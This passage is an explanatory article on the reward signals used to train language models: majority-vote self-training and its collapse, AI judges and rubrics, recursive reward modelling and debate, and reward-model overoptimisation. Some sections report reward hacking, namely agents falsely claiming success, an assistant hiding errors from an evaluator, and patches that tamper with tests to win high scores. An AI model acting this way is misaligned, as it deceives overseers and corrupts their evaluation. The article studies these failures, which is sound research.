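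Some of this improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems on that benchmark, fewer than it solved at medium difficulty. Its answers to the easy problems averaged over 2,300 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of them in about 620 tokens. It probably learned, in part, to finish its answers and present them properly.

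### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and a model that samples eight answers gets 15 four times, 12 twice, and 9 and 20 once each. Many developers train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which calculates each sample's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the sample's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes samples with a positive advantage more likely.

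| Answer | Samples | Reward from the vote | True reward | Advantage from the vote | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 |
| 12 (correct) | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.73 |
| 9 or 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

The vote raises the probability of 15 and lowers that of 12. The cosine between the two lists of advantages, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, is −0.58. In the next vote, 15 will probably win by a larger margin. Once all eight sampled answers are 15, the average reward has risen from 0.5 to 1 and accuracy has fallen from 25% to zero. Training on this problem then stops, because equal rewards give every sample an advantage of zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle and proposes checking answers with external tools, which can overturn a wrong majority answer.

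Taking a majority vote over more samples doesn't help if the model is more likely to give the wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate this problem from sampling error in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability ρ, the chance that the majority of m samples differs from the model's more likely answer is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), which shrinks quickly as m grows. But if ρ is 40%, the more likely answer is wrong, and a vote of 201 samples is wrong at least 98% of the time. Without outside information, there is no way to tell whether a decisive vote is right.

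Zuo and colleagues offer a reason why wrong votes may do less damage than expected. On AIME, the vote initially picked the right answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's mistakes were so scattered that most wrong answers also differed from the wrong answer that won the vote, so they correctly received zero reward.

However, that 92% overstates the quality of the training signal. Suppose the eight samples were 15 twice, 12 once and five other numbers once each. Five of the eight rewards would be correct, but the cosine would still be −0.22. The cosine is negative whenever the vote is wrong and at least one sample is right, because the vote then rewards only wrong samples. A wrong vote does less harm when the mistakes are scattered, but it still doesn't help. The gains on AIME more likely came from problems where the vote was right and from learned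 behavior that carried over to other problems. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that keeping only the winning answer discards information in the other samples, which may include the correct answer.

### How collapse spreads between problems

With longer training, the gains often disappear. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes, and accuracy rose and then fell sharply. When they used the true answers to remove wrong votes from training, performance stayed stable, which is good evidence that the wrong votes caused the drop. The votes also became less accurate before performance fell.

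The eight-sample example can't fully explain this, because a problem trained in isolation would keep its original majority answer and the votes would not get worse. It also doesn't explain why the number of problems matters. Earlier in 2026, Bingxiang He and colleagues found that training was stable on 128 problems or fewer but consistently went wrong on 512 or more. In extreme cases, models end up giving the same answer to every problem.

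An explanation from October 2026 is that problems influence one another through the network's shared parameters. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models N problems with two possible answers each. If p is the probability of one answer, a vote of three samples pushes its log odds z at an average rate proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

which always favours the answer that is ahead. Each problem's log odds have a part of their own and a part that all problems share, such as a general liking for small numbers. The total push on problem i is then proportional to

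F(zᵢ)/N + λ² × (the average of F over all problems),

where λ measures the strength of the shared part. Each problem's own part moves only when that problem comes up, but the shared part moves at every step.

If half the problems lean each way, the average is zero. But any small imbalance grows while the problems are undecided (p roughly between 0.21 and 0.79). Adding problems slows each one's own progress, so they stay undecided longer and the imbalance has more time to grow. Eventually it can pull every problem to the same answer.

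In Ding's simulations, this happened when λ²N log(F*/F₀) exceeded about 2.6, where F₀ is the initial value of F for the favoured answer and F* is its maximum, 0.096. If the model initially assigns 62% probability to its answer to each problem and λ is 0.1, the critical number of problems is about 500. Doubling λ reduces it to about 125. A model that starts out confident enough never collapses in this way.

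Ding also tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. This supports the mechanism, but the theory's predictions about which Transformer runs would collapse were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse.

### What exploration can prevent

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (November 2026), Hwang and Hwang return to the case of a single problem. Rewarding agreement reinforces the answer the policy already gives most often, making that answer even more likely. Developers try to counter this with exploration terms, which keep the probability spread over many answers. Hwang and Hwang calculate how strong these terms must be.

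When each answer's reward is the chance that another sample agrees with it, training can be given a term that pulls the policy towards equal probability on ten answers. Only collapsed policies are stable if the term's coefficient is below 0.1, and only spread-out policies are stable if it is above 0.28. Between those values, the outcome depends on where training starts, and a policy that has begun to favour one answer needs a stronger pull to spread out. With the majority-vote reward and groups of 16 samples, the two boundaries are 0.36 and 0.77, so a coefficient that prevents collapse under one reward can fail under the other.

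A large enough bonus for rare answers also works. Suppose 15 of 16 samples agree, and each sample's bonus is c times the negative logarithm of its answer's share of the group. The sample that disagrees receives c log 16, and each of the others receives 1 for agreeing plus c log(16/15). The rare answer receives more if c log 15 > 1, which requires c to be above about 0.37. In general, when one sample in a group of G disagrees, the threshold is 1/log(G − 1).

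That threshold applies when the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the bonus is added after the division, its coefficient has to be two to three times as large. As the samples come to agree, their rewards vary less, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation strengthens the reward relative to anything added later. GRPO adds the usual KL penalty after the division, so the penalty weakens relative to the reward as the policy concentrates. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes answers more random, changes how fast the policy collapses but not whether it does.

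In a test on mathematics problems, preventing collapse with a bonus for rare answers made a single answer less likely to be correct than training without the bonus, but made it more likely that at least one of 32 answers was correct. The bonus is therefore useful if a verifier can pick out the correct answer afterwards, but harmful if users see only one answer. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike leaves their order unchanged, so it can keep a correct minority answer available but can't make it the majority.

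Ding tested a bonus for variety across problems, which discourages a model from giving them all the same answer. The bonus worked in the simulations, but the Transformer collapsed to another shared pattern and its accuracy still fell.

### Buying labels where a wrong vote does most damage

Correcting a wrong majority takes outside information, such as a true answer or an AI judge's verdict. In the May 2026 study that traced collapse to wrong votes, Wang, Lu and colleagues also bought true answers for 20% of the problems and chose them by how much a wrong vote would distort the update. Their measure, the corrective advantage gap, is the length of the difference between the two lists of advantages:

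gap = √[Σ (true advantage − advantage from the vote)²].

The gap is 0 when the vote is right. It is 5.0 for the eight samples in the table and 4.4 for the scattered version. If none of the eight samples were correct and four of them agreed, the gap would be 2.8, because the true advantages would all be zero. In the simplest case, where the samples have equally large and unrelated effects on the network, the cosine between the two updates is 1 − gap²/(2G), which again gives −0.58 for the samples in the table.

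Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so the method, called CARE, predicts the gap instead. A small classifier estimates whether each vote is right from the spread of answers, their lengths and the network's internal activations. CARE keeps the votes it rates most reliable as pseudo-labels and gives less weight to those with lower estimated reliability. For the remaining problems, another classifier predicts the gap. CARE obtains true answers for the problems with the largest predicted gaps and discards the rest. It also uses these true answers to train both classifiers.

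The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. In the two middle columns, the policy trained on purchased answers for 20% of the problems and on majority votes for the rest.

| Qwen3 model | Votes only | Random 20% bought | 20% with the largest true gap bought | CARE | All true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| 4 billion | 32.0 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
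| 8 billion | 36.5 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between voting and full supervision. With the smallest model, it matched full supervision once the budget rose to 40% of the labels.

Buying labels for randomly chosen problems hardly helped, because the other 80% of problems still included many wrong votes. CARE also beat the method that chose problems by their true gap, although it had only predictions of that gap, so its advantage must come largely from discarding doubtful votes. Consistent with this, every competing method improved when Wang, Lu and colleagues dropped its pseudo-labels and trained only on the purchased answers. CARE still beat most of them, so the reliable votes probably helped. But a designer with a small budget may gain more from ignoring bad pseudo-labels than from choosing exactly which answers to buy.

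## AI judges and written rubrics

CARE needs true answers, and incident reports and legal memos have no answer key. A person can read and judge them, but a language model can do so in seconds for a few cents. AI judges can replace human raters, and researchers have also proposed using them to help people judge work they cannot judge well alone.

### From human raters to AI feedback

The approach became well known through *Constitutional AI*, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2022. They wanted to train a chatbot to avoid harm without having people label thousands of harmful answers, so they wrote a short list of principles. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using one of the principles and rewrote it, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. The model then produced pairs of answers, and a language model picked the one in each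 pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these picks and used its scores for reinforcement learning as usual. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

Only the source of the labels had changed, but a developer could now revise the standard by editing a sentence and rerunning the labelling.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with people's choices between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can approximate human judgments on everyday questions, where readers can usually see which answer is better, but it shows little about work in which people miss the errors too.

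### One verdict, from prompt to score

Suppose the coding assistant also writes a report after each outage, explaining what went wrong and how to prevent it. To compare two reports, a program sends the judge a prompt with the criteria, the server logs, both reports and the required verdict format. The program then extracts from the judge's response either a choice or a probability that the first report is better. The judge can also score one report at a time, for example from 1 to 5.

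An AI judge's verdict can depend on which of two reports comes first. If the judge gives report A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 45% when it comes second, a single call would favour whichever report came first. Developers therefore often run both orders and average the results, which gives A 57.5% here. Averaging cancels a constant preference for one position, but it doesn't improve the judge's reasons for choosing either report. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of AI judges on research proposals, found that swapping the order changed the probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and that models with larger changes tended to be less accurate after averaging.

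Verdicts also vary between identical calls, because a language model normally samples its words at random. *RAR²* (2026) separates this noise from real differences between answers. For a yes-or-no criterion, let q be the probability that the judge says yes to a particular answer. Across answers, the variance of a single verdict is

Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)],

where the first term reflects differences between answers and the second is noise. Averaging K verdicts on each answer divides the noise by K. If φ is the share of a single verdict's variance that comes from real differences, the share for the average is

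ρ = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ).

With φ = 0.2, four verdicts raise this share to 50%, and 16 raise it to 80%.

A developer could avoid the noise by making the judge always choose its most probable next word. In *RAR²*'s experiments, this made verdicts more stable but lowered their agreement with experts by more than 15%. A stable judge can repeat the same wrong verdict, so it still needs to be checked against people.

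Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. A language model produces text from left to right, so an explanation written after the verdict can't affect it. More reasoning doesn't always help. Baig and colleagues plotted accuracy against effort for five models judging research proposals, and only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 improved both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

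### Training a judge to reason

A generative reward model is a judge that writes out its evaluation and is used as a reward model. Developers can train one by reinforcement learning on comparisons with known labels. The judge writes several evaluations of the same pair, and each evaluation gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label. If five of eight verdicts match, the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO gives those five an advantage of 0.77 and the other three −1.29. Nobody has to write example evaluations, which saves developers a lot of work. But because there are only two possible verdicts, poor reasoning reaches the right one about half the time, and training then reinforces that reasoning.

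Reasoning also makes every verdict take more time and compute. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model produce several quick answers first. If at least 80% of them agree, the model returns the shared answer. Otherwise, it writes several longer chains of reasoning, and a small scoring network picks the best. About 58% of the benchmark cases needed no long reasoning.

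The savings depend on how much more reasoning costs than a quick answer. With five quick answers per case, skipping the reasoning in 58% of cases saves money only if reasoning costs more than about nine times as much as one quick answer. If it costs 20 times as much, the average cost per case falls by a third.

Agreement is also an imperfect sign that a case is easy. If a judge picks between two reports at random, at least four of five quick verdicts still agree 37.5% of the time. The problem of confident majorities applies here too. If a bias makes each quick verdict wrong 90% of the time, then in 92% of cases the judge returns the wrong verdict and skips the reasoning that might have corrected it.

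A version with 7 billion parameters averaged 70.1 on a benchmark of chat, mathematics, code and safety, the same as a conventional Skywork reward model with 8 billion. It scored higher than the Skywork model on the hard comparisons (59.5 against 46.6) but lower on the easy ones (79.5 against 89.0). The models differ in more than their use of reasoning, so these results only suggest that reasoning helps on hard cases.

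### Turning a vague goal into weighted criteria

"Write a good incident report" leaves a judge a lot of room for interpretation. A rubric replaces the goal with separate criteria, each with a weight. The reward is

S = (1/W) Σ wᵣcᵣ,

where wᵣ is the weight of criterion r, cᵣ is the share of the judge's verdicts that say the answer meets it, and W is the sum of the positive weights. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights.

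Report A below is short, correctly gives the cause as an expired security certificate, and explains how to renew it. Report B is longer and gives the cause as a database that was in fact working normally. The judge detects B's false claim in two of five readings.

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the true cause | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Proposes a fix | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Proposes a new automatic test | 2 | 0 | 1 |
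| Says which users were affected | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives a timeline | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contains a false statement | −2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Reward** | | **0.58** | **0.60** |

Report B gets the higher reward, although an engineer who followed it would repair the wrong system. The judge is right that B proposes a fix and a test. But a fix has no value unless the diagnosis is right, and the weighted sum adds its points anyway. Raising the weight on identifying the true cause from 4 to 6 puts A ahead, 0.64 to 0.51. Counting the fix and the test only when the cause is right works better and cuts B's reward to 0.18. With either change, the designer has to foresee the problem, much as with a hand-written reward program.

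With a rubric, unlike a single overall score, the designer can see where B's points came from. Experts can also contribute their knowledge once per task, and the judge can then apply it to any number of answers.

### Unreliable criteria and badly written ones

Rubrics don't remove the noise in a judge's verdicts. Suppose one criterion is that a report should be reassuring, and the judge marks the criterion as met half the time, whichever report it reads. If it judges each of 16 reports once, about eight will pass, and training will reinforce whatever those eight happen to have in common.

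The method in *RAR²* judges every answer several times and estimates ρ for each criterion. It keeps a criterion for a given prompt only if there is sufficient confidence that real differences account for at least half the variance in the averaged verdicts. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal. Dropping unreliable criteria raised the HealthBench score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 46.2 to 49.7 and that of a 30-billion-parameter one from 69.7 to 74.3. Scores on tests in finance, law and other professions also rose.

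The comparison method also averaged repeated verdicts, so the gain came from selecting criteria and not just from asking the judge more often. But rubric verdicts also determined the test scores, so the result is better evidence that training became more efficient than evidence that doctors would prefer the answers.

Filtering can remove the most important criterion, since it may also be the hardest to judge. If the judge scored the criteria for the true cause and for false statements inconsistently, dropping both would give report B a perfect 1 and report A 0.38. *RAR²* lets designers protect certain criteria from removal, which helps if they know which ones matter.

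Expert rubrics are expensive, so some systems have a language model write a new one for every prompt. This can make a judge less accurate. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, found that a Qwen judge with 8 billion parameters picked the best answer 57.0% of the time without a rubric and 50.6% with one it had written itself after seeing only the question. In a sample of failures, the most common faults were missing criteria (34.2%) and criteria that were rigid or did not fit the answers (24.1%).

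The effect differed a lot by subject. With its own rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 45.0% to 56.7% on questions with precise instructions but fell from 68.0% to 60.9% on safety. Precise instructions already contain most of the criteria, so a model can list them. A request for something harmful may lead the model to list what a complete answer would include, and those criteria would count against a refusal.

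Yue and colleagues replaced these rubrics with one reusable guide for each subject. A stronger model proposed several procedures for comparing answers, the researchers kept those that worked best on 100 labelled cases, and the model then added principles for particular situations. Unlike a list of criteria, such a guide can make the judge check the diagnosis first and ignore the rest if the diagnosis is wrong. The Qwen judge's accuracy rose to 70.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 68.3% to 86.8%. These are large gains from only 100 labels, though part of the improvement may come from learning the benchmark's conventions, since the labelled cases and test cases came from the same benchmark.

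### Judging agents that use computers

A judge of a computer-use agent has to work out from a long record whether the agent finished its task. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 attempts at tasks on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android phones. Three people labelled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The labelling took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per attempt. The researchers then tested 27 models as judges, giving each one the text of the agent's reasoning and actions and, by default, the last five screenshots.

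Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate at 89.7%, close to the 90% that the researchers describe as a common working standard for training. Its accuracy fell to 69.7% on 284 hard attempts, mostly ones that the human annotators had disagreed on. A judge that rejected every attempt would have done about as well there, because about 70% of them had failed. The average model scored 52%.

Across all judges, wrongly accepting a failed attempt was three times as common as wrongly rejecting a successful one, and the most frequent error was accepting an unfinished task. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing its reasoning and actions from the record lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge saw made little difference to accuracy. An agent that wrongly announces success is therefore likely to be rewarded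 for it, much like the assistant that hides error messages from a human evaluator.

Even a fairly accurate judge can give a poor training signal when success is rare. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 91.1% of successful attempts and rejected 88.9% of failed ones. If a policy succeeds 10% of the time and these rates stay the same, accepted successes would make up 9.1% of all attempts and accepted failures 10.0%, so more than half of the rewarded attempts would be failures.

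Running the judges differently helped little. Repeating the same call changed 6–9% of verdicts, and a majority vote of three top models beat the best single model by only about one point. For 99% of attempts, at least one model in the pool gave the correct verdict, but voting did not reliably select it.

Cost is the other obstacle. Judging the full set once with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or 10 cents per attempt. That is far less than 47 minutes of human work would cost, but a million verdicts for a training run would cost around $100,000. The best judge that cost less than $3 for the full set scored only 57.0% on the hard attempts.

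Sun, Cheng and colleagues therefore trained two judges, called OS-Shepherd, on attempts for which several strong models had given nearly the same verdict. The larger judge scored 62.7% on the hard attempts, and the two cost 30 to 60 times less to run than the leading judges. A designer might use such a judge for most attempts and collect a few true labels to correct its average error.

### Judging research proposals

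A careful person can eventually establish what happened in a computer task, but the true reward for a research proposal is whether the work turns out to be valuable, which may take years to learn. Baig and colleagues used the judgement of experienced AI safety researchers as a substitute.

They started with 93 human-written proposals and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have prompted them. After discarding poor questions and adding some of their own, they had 45, and Claude wrote three new proposals for each. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

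Before the discussion, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their own discussion only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The benchmark therefore keeps only pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two at least two points apart. It also limits each proposal to at most ten pairs. These rules left 92 pairs, and other researchers agreed with their labels an estimated 77% of the time.

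Claude Fable 5 agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the lowest-scoring model about 41%. Every model except Fable 5 was within the range expected from guessing, which is wide because the 95% margin of error for 92 pairs is about ten points either way. With so few pairs, we can tell that models are worse than experts on them, but we can hardly rank the models.

Part of the gap comes from the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Models tended to pick the proposal that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right 69% of the time on the other 74 pairs, which implies that it got only about 4 of these 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points on average. Giving models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others, and several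 appeared to copy simple patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The objection is a fair reason not to treat 60% as the limit of what the model can do. It also weakens the human labels, which record confident first impressions rather than the results of trying the research.

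Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging research, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The abilities that helped them on those tests have not clearly carried over to this task.

For a designer who wants to reward good research ideas, the 53% may be a bigger problem than the 60%. The benchmark left out most possible pairs because the experts' preferences were too uncertain or too close. Even a judge that matched the experts perfectly would give little reliable signal on those pairs.

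### Using trained assistants to judge the next system

In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person judges an agent's work with help from other trained agents. The designer first trains an agent A₁ on a task simple enough for a person to judge alone. A₁ then helps the person evaluate a more capable agent A₂, A₂ helps evaluate A₃, and so on. Someone judging a novel, for example, might get a plot summary from one assistant and an analysis of the characters from another. Each assistant's task is narrower than writing the novel, and the designer also trains the assistants with reward models.

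Applied to the coding assistant, this offers an answer to the problem of claims such as "this patch opens no security hole". A reviewer can't check every possible attack, but a second agent can search for one that works, and she only has to check the attack it finds. In the notation of logic, she wants to establish

∃x ∀y φ(x, y):

there is a patch x such that, for every attack y, the patch withstands the attack. One agent proposes x, the other proposes y, and the person checks φ for that single case. Every further level of assistance adds another alternation of "there is" and "for every". Leike and colleagues point out that mathematicians can write almost any statement they care about with finitely many alternations, which suggests that the method could cover a wide range of tasks. However, the patch is only as safe as the attacker is skilful. If the second agent misses a flaw, the person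 sees nothing wrong.

She also has to divide the evaluation into parts without leaving anything out. If nobody checks whether the patch slows the product down, training may produce patches that do. Rubrics with missing criteria have the same weakness. The proposal is to have one agent suggest how to divide the evaluation and another look for gaps.

### Debate and critique

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses AI systems to find faults for a human judge. Two models argue for different answers, and a person decides which one won. Each model has an incentive to expose the other's errors, so the judge can concentrate on the one step they dispute. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks could settle a far larger class of problems this way than by checking a single proposed answer. The result assumes that lying is harder than refuting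 a lie, since otherwise the model that lies better would win.

In critique, a model points out flaws. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that these critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries they would otherwise have missed. Their measurements also suggested that models sometimes recognised a bad answer but failed to explain what was wrong with it, in which case a human judge can't use the model's knowledge.

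*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known positive result for debate. Judges answered questions about a story they could not read, after two models that could read it had argued for opposite answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time with the debate and 60% without it, while model judges were right 76% of the time with it and 48% without it. But the debaters could quote the story, so the debate gave judges facts they lacked. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) found that debate also beat having the judge answer directly when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but gave mixed results when the judge already had all the information.

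The discussions in *TASTE* were not adversarial, but they fit this pattern. Among judgements made with strong confidence, agreement with outside researchers was 59% before discussion and 68% afterwards. Across all judgements, it fell from 53% to 49%, so discussion did not help overall. Some discussions corrected plain misreadings, which a quotation can settle more readily than the question other discussions addressed, whether a technique would work.

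All these methods assume that judging work is easier than producing it, at least with help. The evidence for this is fairly good where a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, as with a working attack or a misquoted source. The computer-use results are more mixed. In nearly every case at least one model reached the right verdict, so an assistant has correct verdicts to draw on, but even the best models accepted many failures that looked like successes. Research proposals are the hardest case for this assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 could write 135 of them, but later models could barely predict which ones experts would prefer. A fluent writer can therefore be a poor assistant to a judge, though this does not show that producing *good* proposals is easier than judging them.

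### How errors pass from one level to the next

Leike and colleagues compare the argument for a chain of agents to a proof by induction. If A₁ behaves as intended, and each agent that behaves as intended helps train another that does too, then all of them behave as intended. Real agents make mistakes, so the argument works only if the mistakes stay bounded from one level to the next. The 2018 proposal leaves open whether they do.

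In a simple model, each agent misses 2% of flaws through its own limitations, plus b times the share that the previous agent missed. With b = 0.5, the share missed never rises above 4%, however long the chain. With b = 1.5, it grows from 2% to 5%, 9.5%, 16% and 26% over five levels. This growth is hard for the person to notice, because at every level she does less of the evaluation herself and relies more on her assistants.

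Leike and colleagues suggest keeping b small by using groups of agents, or agents trained to look for one another's mistakes. Groups help most when their members fail on different cases, but the computer-use judges mostly failed on the same ones. OS-Shepherd is a small example of one generation of judges training the next. Keeping only the attempts on which strong judges agreed removes many random errors, but if all the judges accept an agent's false report of success, the mistake enters the training data with their unanimous agreement. The larger OS-Shepherd model caught 60.1% of the failures in the hard set, compared with 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, but it is also a much smaller model, so the difference does not show how much error it inherited. Measuring that would require human labels at every level, including the levels where people most need help.

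## What happens when a policy is optimised against the estimate

Reward models and AI judges overrate some answers and underrate others. Over a random sample of answers, these mistakes may nearly cancel. But optimisation favours answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrated it.

### Choosing the highest score selects for errors

Suppose a patch's score is its true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed across patches with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score of a randomly chosen patch is right on average. But if the assistant writes 16 patches and keeps the one with the highest score, that patch has an average score of 2.5 and an average true reward of only 1.25. The other 1.25 is error. In general, the real share of the winner's score is

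Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error)),

so halving the size of the errors would raise it from 50% to 80%.

More selection still helps in this example. The highest-scoring of 256 patches has an average true reward of 2.0, although its average score is 4.0. The true reward can fall only if some answers have a very high score and a low true reward. Suppose 1% of patches tamper with the tests, and the reward model scores them at 10 when their true reward is −5. Best-of-N then picks a tampering patch whenever one is available.

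| N | KL divergence | Chance that the winner tampers | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 8% | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 47% | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 92% | 9.5 | −4.5 |

The true reward peaks at around seven candidates, but the peak can't be detected from the scores. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern in real training runs, where the training reward keeps rising while scores on other tests peak and then decline. The policy may write long, confident answers that are no more helpful, or repeat rare words that happen to trigger a high reward. These are cases of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

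### Measuring the rise and fall

To observe the decline, researchers need the true reward of a very large number of answers, which is too expensive if people have to judge them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised GPT-3 policies against them. To track the "true" reward, they scored the policies' answers with the gold model.

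It rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward closely followed

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the gain reaches 1 at a KL divergence of 4 and is back to zero at 16. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and bends down more gradually. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, so its success there was a real prediction.

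Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

In these experiments, the larger policy did not exploit the reward model's flaws sooner, although a more capable policy might be expected to. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. This brief comparison covered only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence about today's much larger models.

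Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same reward, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

If the errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold reward would have kept rising, as in the example without tampering. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have had a different distribution or that another kind of failure was involved. Their method probably misses some failures, because the gold model is a reward model from the same family. If both models score confident answers too highly, the gold reward rises as the policy becomes more confident, even if people would like the answers less.

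Overoptimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The formula fitted well, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

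### How much comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If a designer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Their theory treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of true rewards with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The designer chooses which pairs to compare without knowing their rewards, and the policy then picks a relevant answer. Its average gain over the starting policy is at most

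σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. One bound comes from the divergence. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so the reward R of its answer is normal with some mean μ. A standard inequality from information theory then implies that, for any t > 0, a policy with divergence K can gain at most

K/t + (1/t) log E[exp(t(R − μ))] = K/t + tσ²/2,

where the average is under the starting policy. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

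The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and picking any other answer gains nothing on average because nothing is known about it. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the 2M answers, or of the roughly 2pM that are relevant. The largest of n normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log n) on average, which gives the logarithm. Both bounds apply, so the gain is at most the smaller of the two.

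Aouad and colleagues also show that a designer can get close to this limit. With 1,000 comparisons, the designer can compare every pair among 44 answers, which takes 946 comparisons and reveals their full order. With M comparisons, this method ranks about √(2M) answers. Since log √(2M) is half of log 2M, the method's gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are large. Noisy labels lower the gain but don't change how it grows.

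The returns to extra labels diminish quickly. If p = 1 and K is not the limit, the bound is 3.90σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.39σ for a million, so a thousand times as many labels raise it by about 38%.

The law also suggests a limit on how far to optimise, since divergence beyond log(1 + 2pM) can't raise the bound. For 1,000 comparisons and p = 1, this limit is about 7.6, which corresponds to choosing among roughly 5,400 candidates.

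However, the theory explains only why the gain levels off and doesn't explain why it falls. It uses an ideal reward model whose score for each answer is the average true reward given the data. Every policy's average score then equals its average true reward, so raising the score can't lower the true reward. The theory also assumes that a label on one answer gives no information about the rewards of unlabelled answers, whereas real reward models are useful largely because they generalise to answers without labels.

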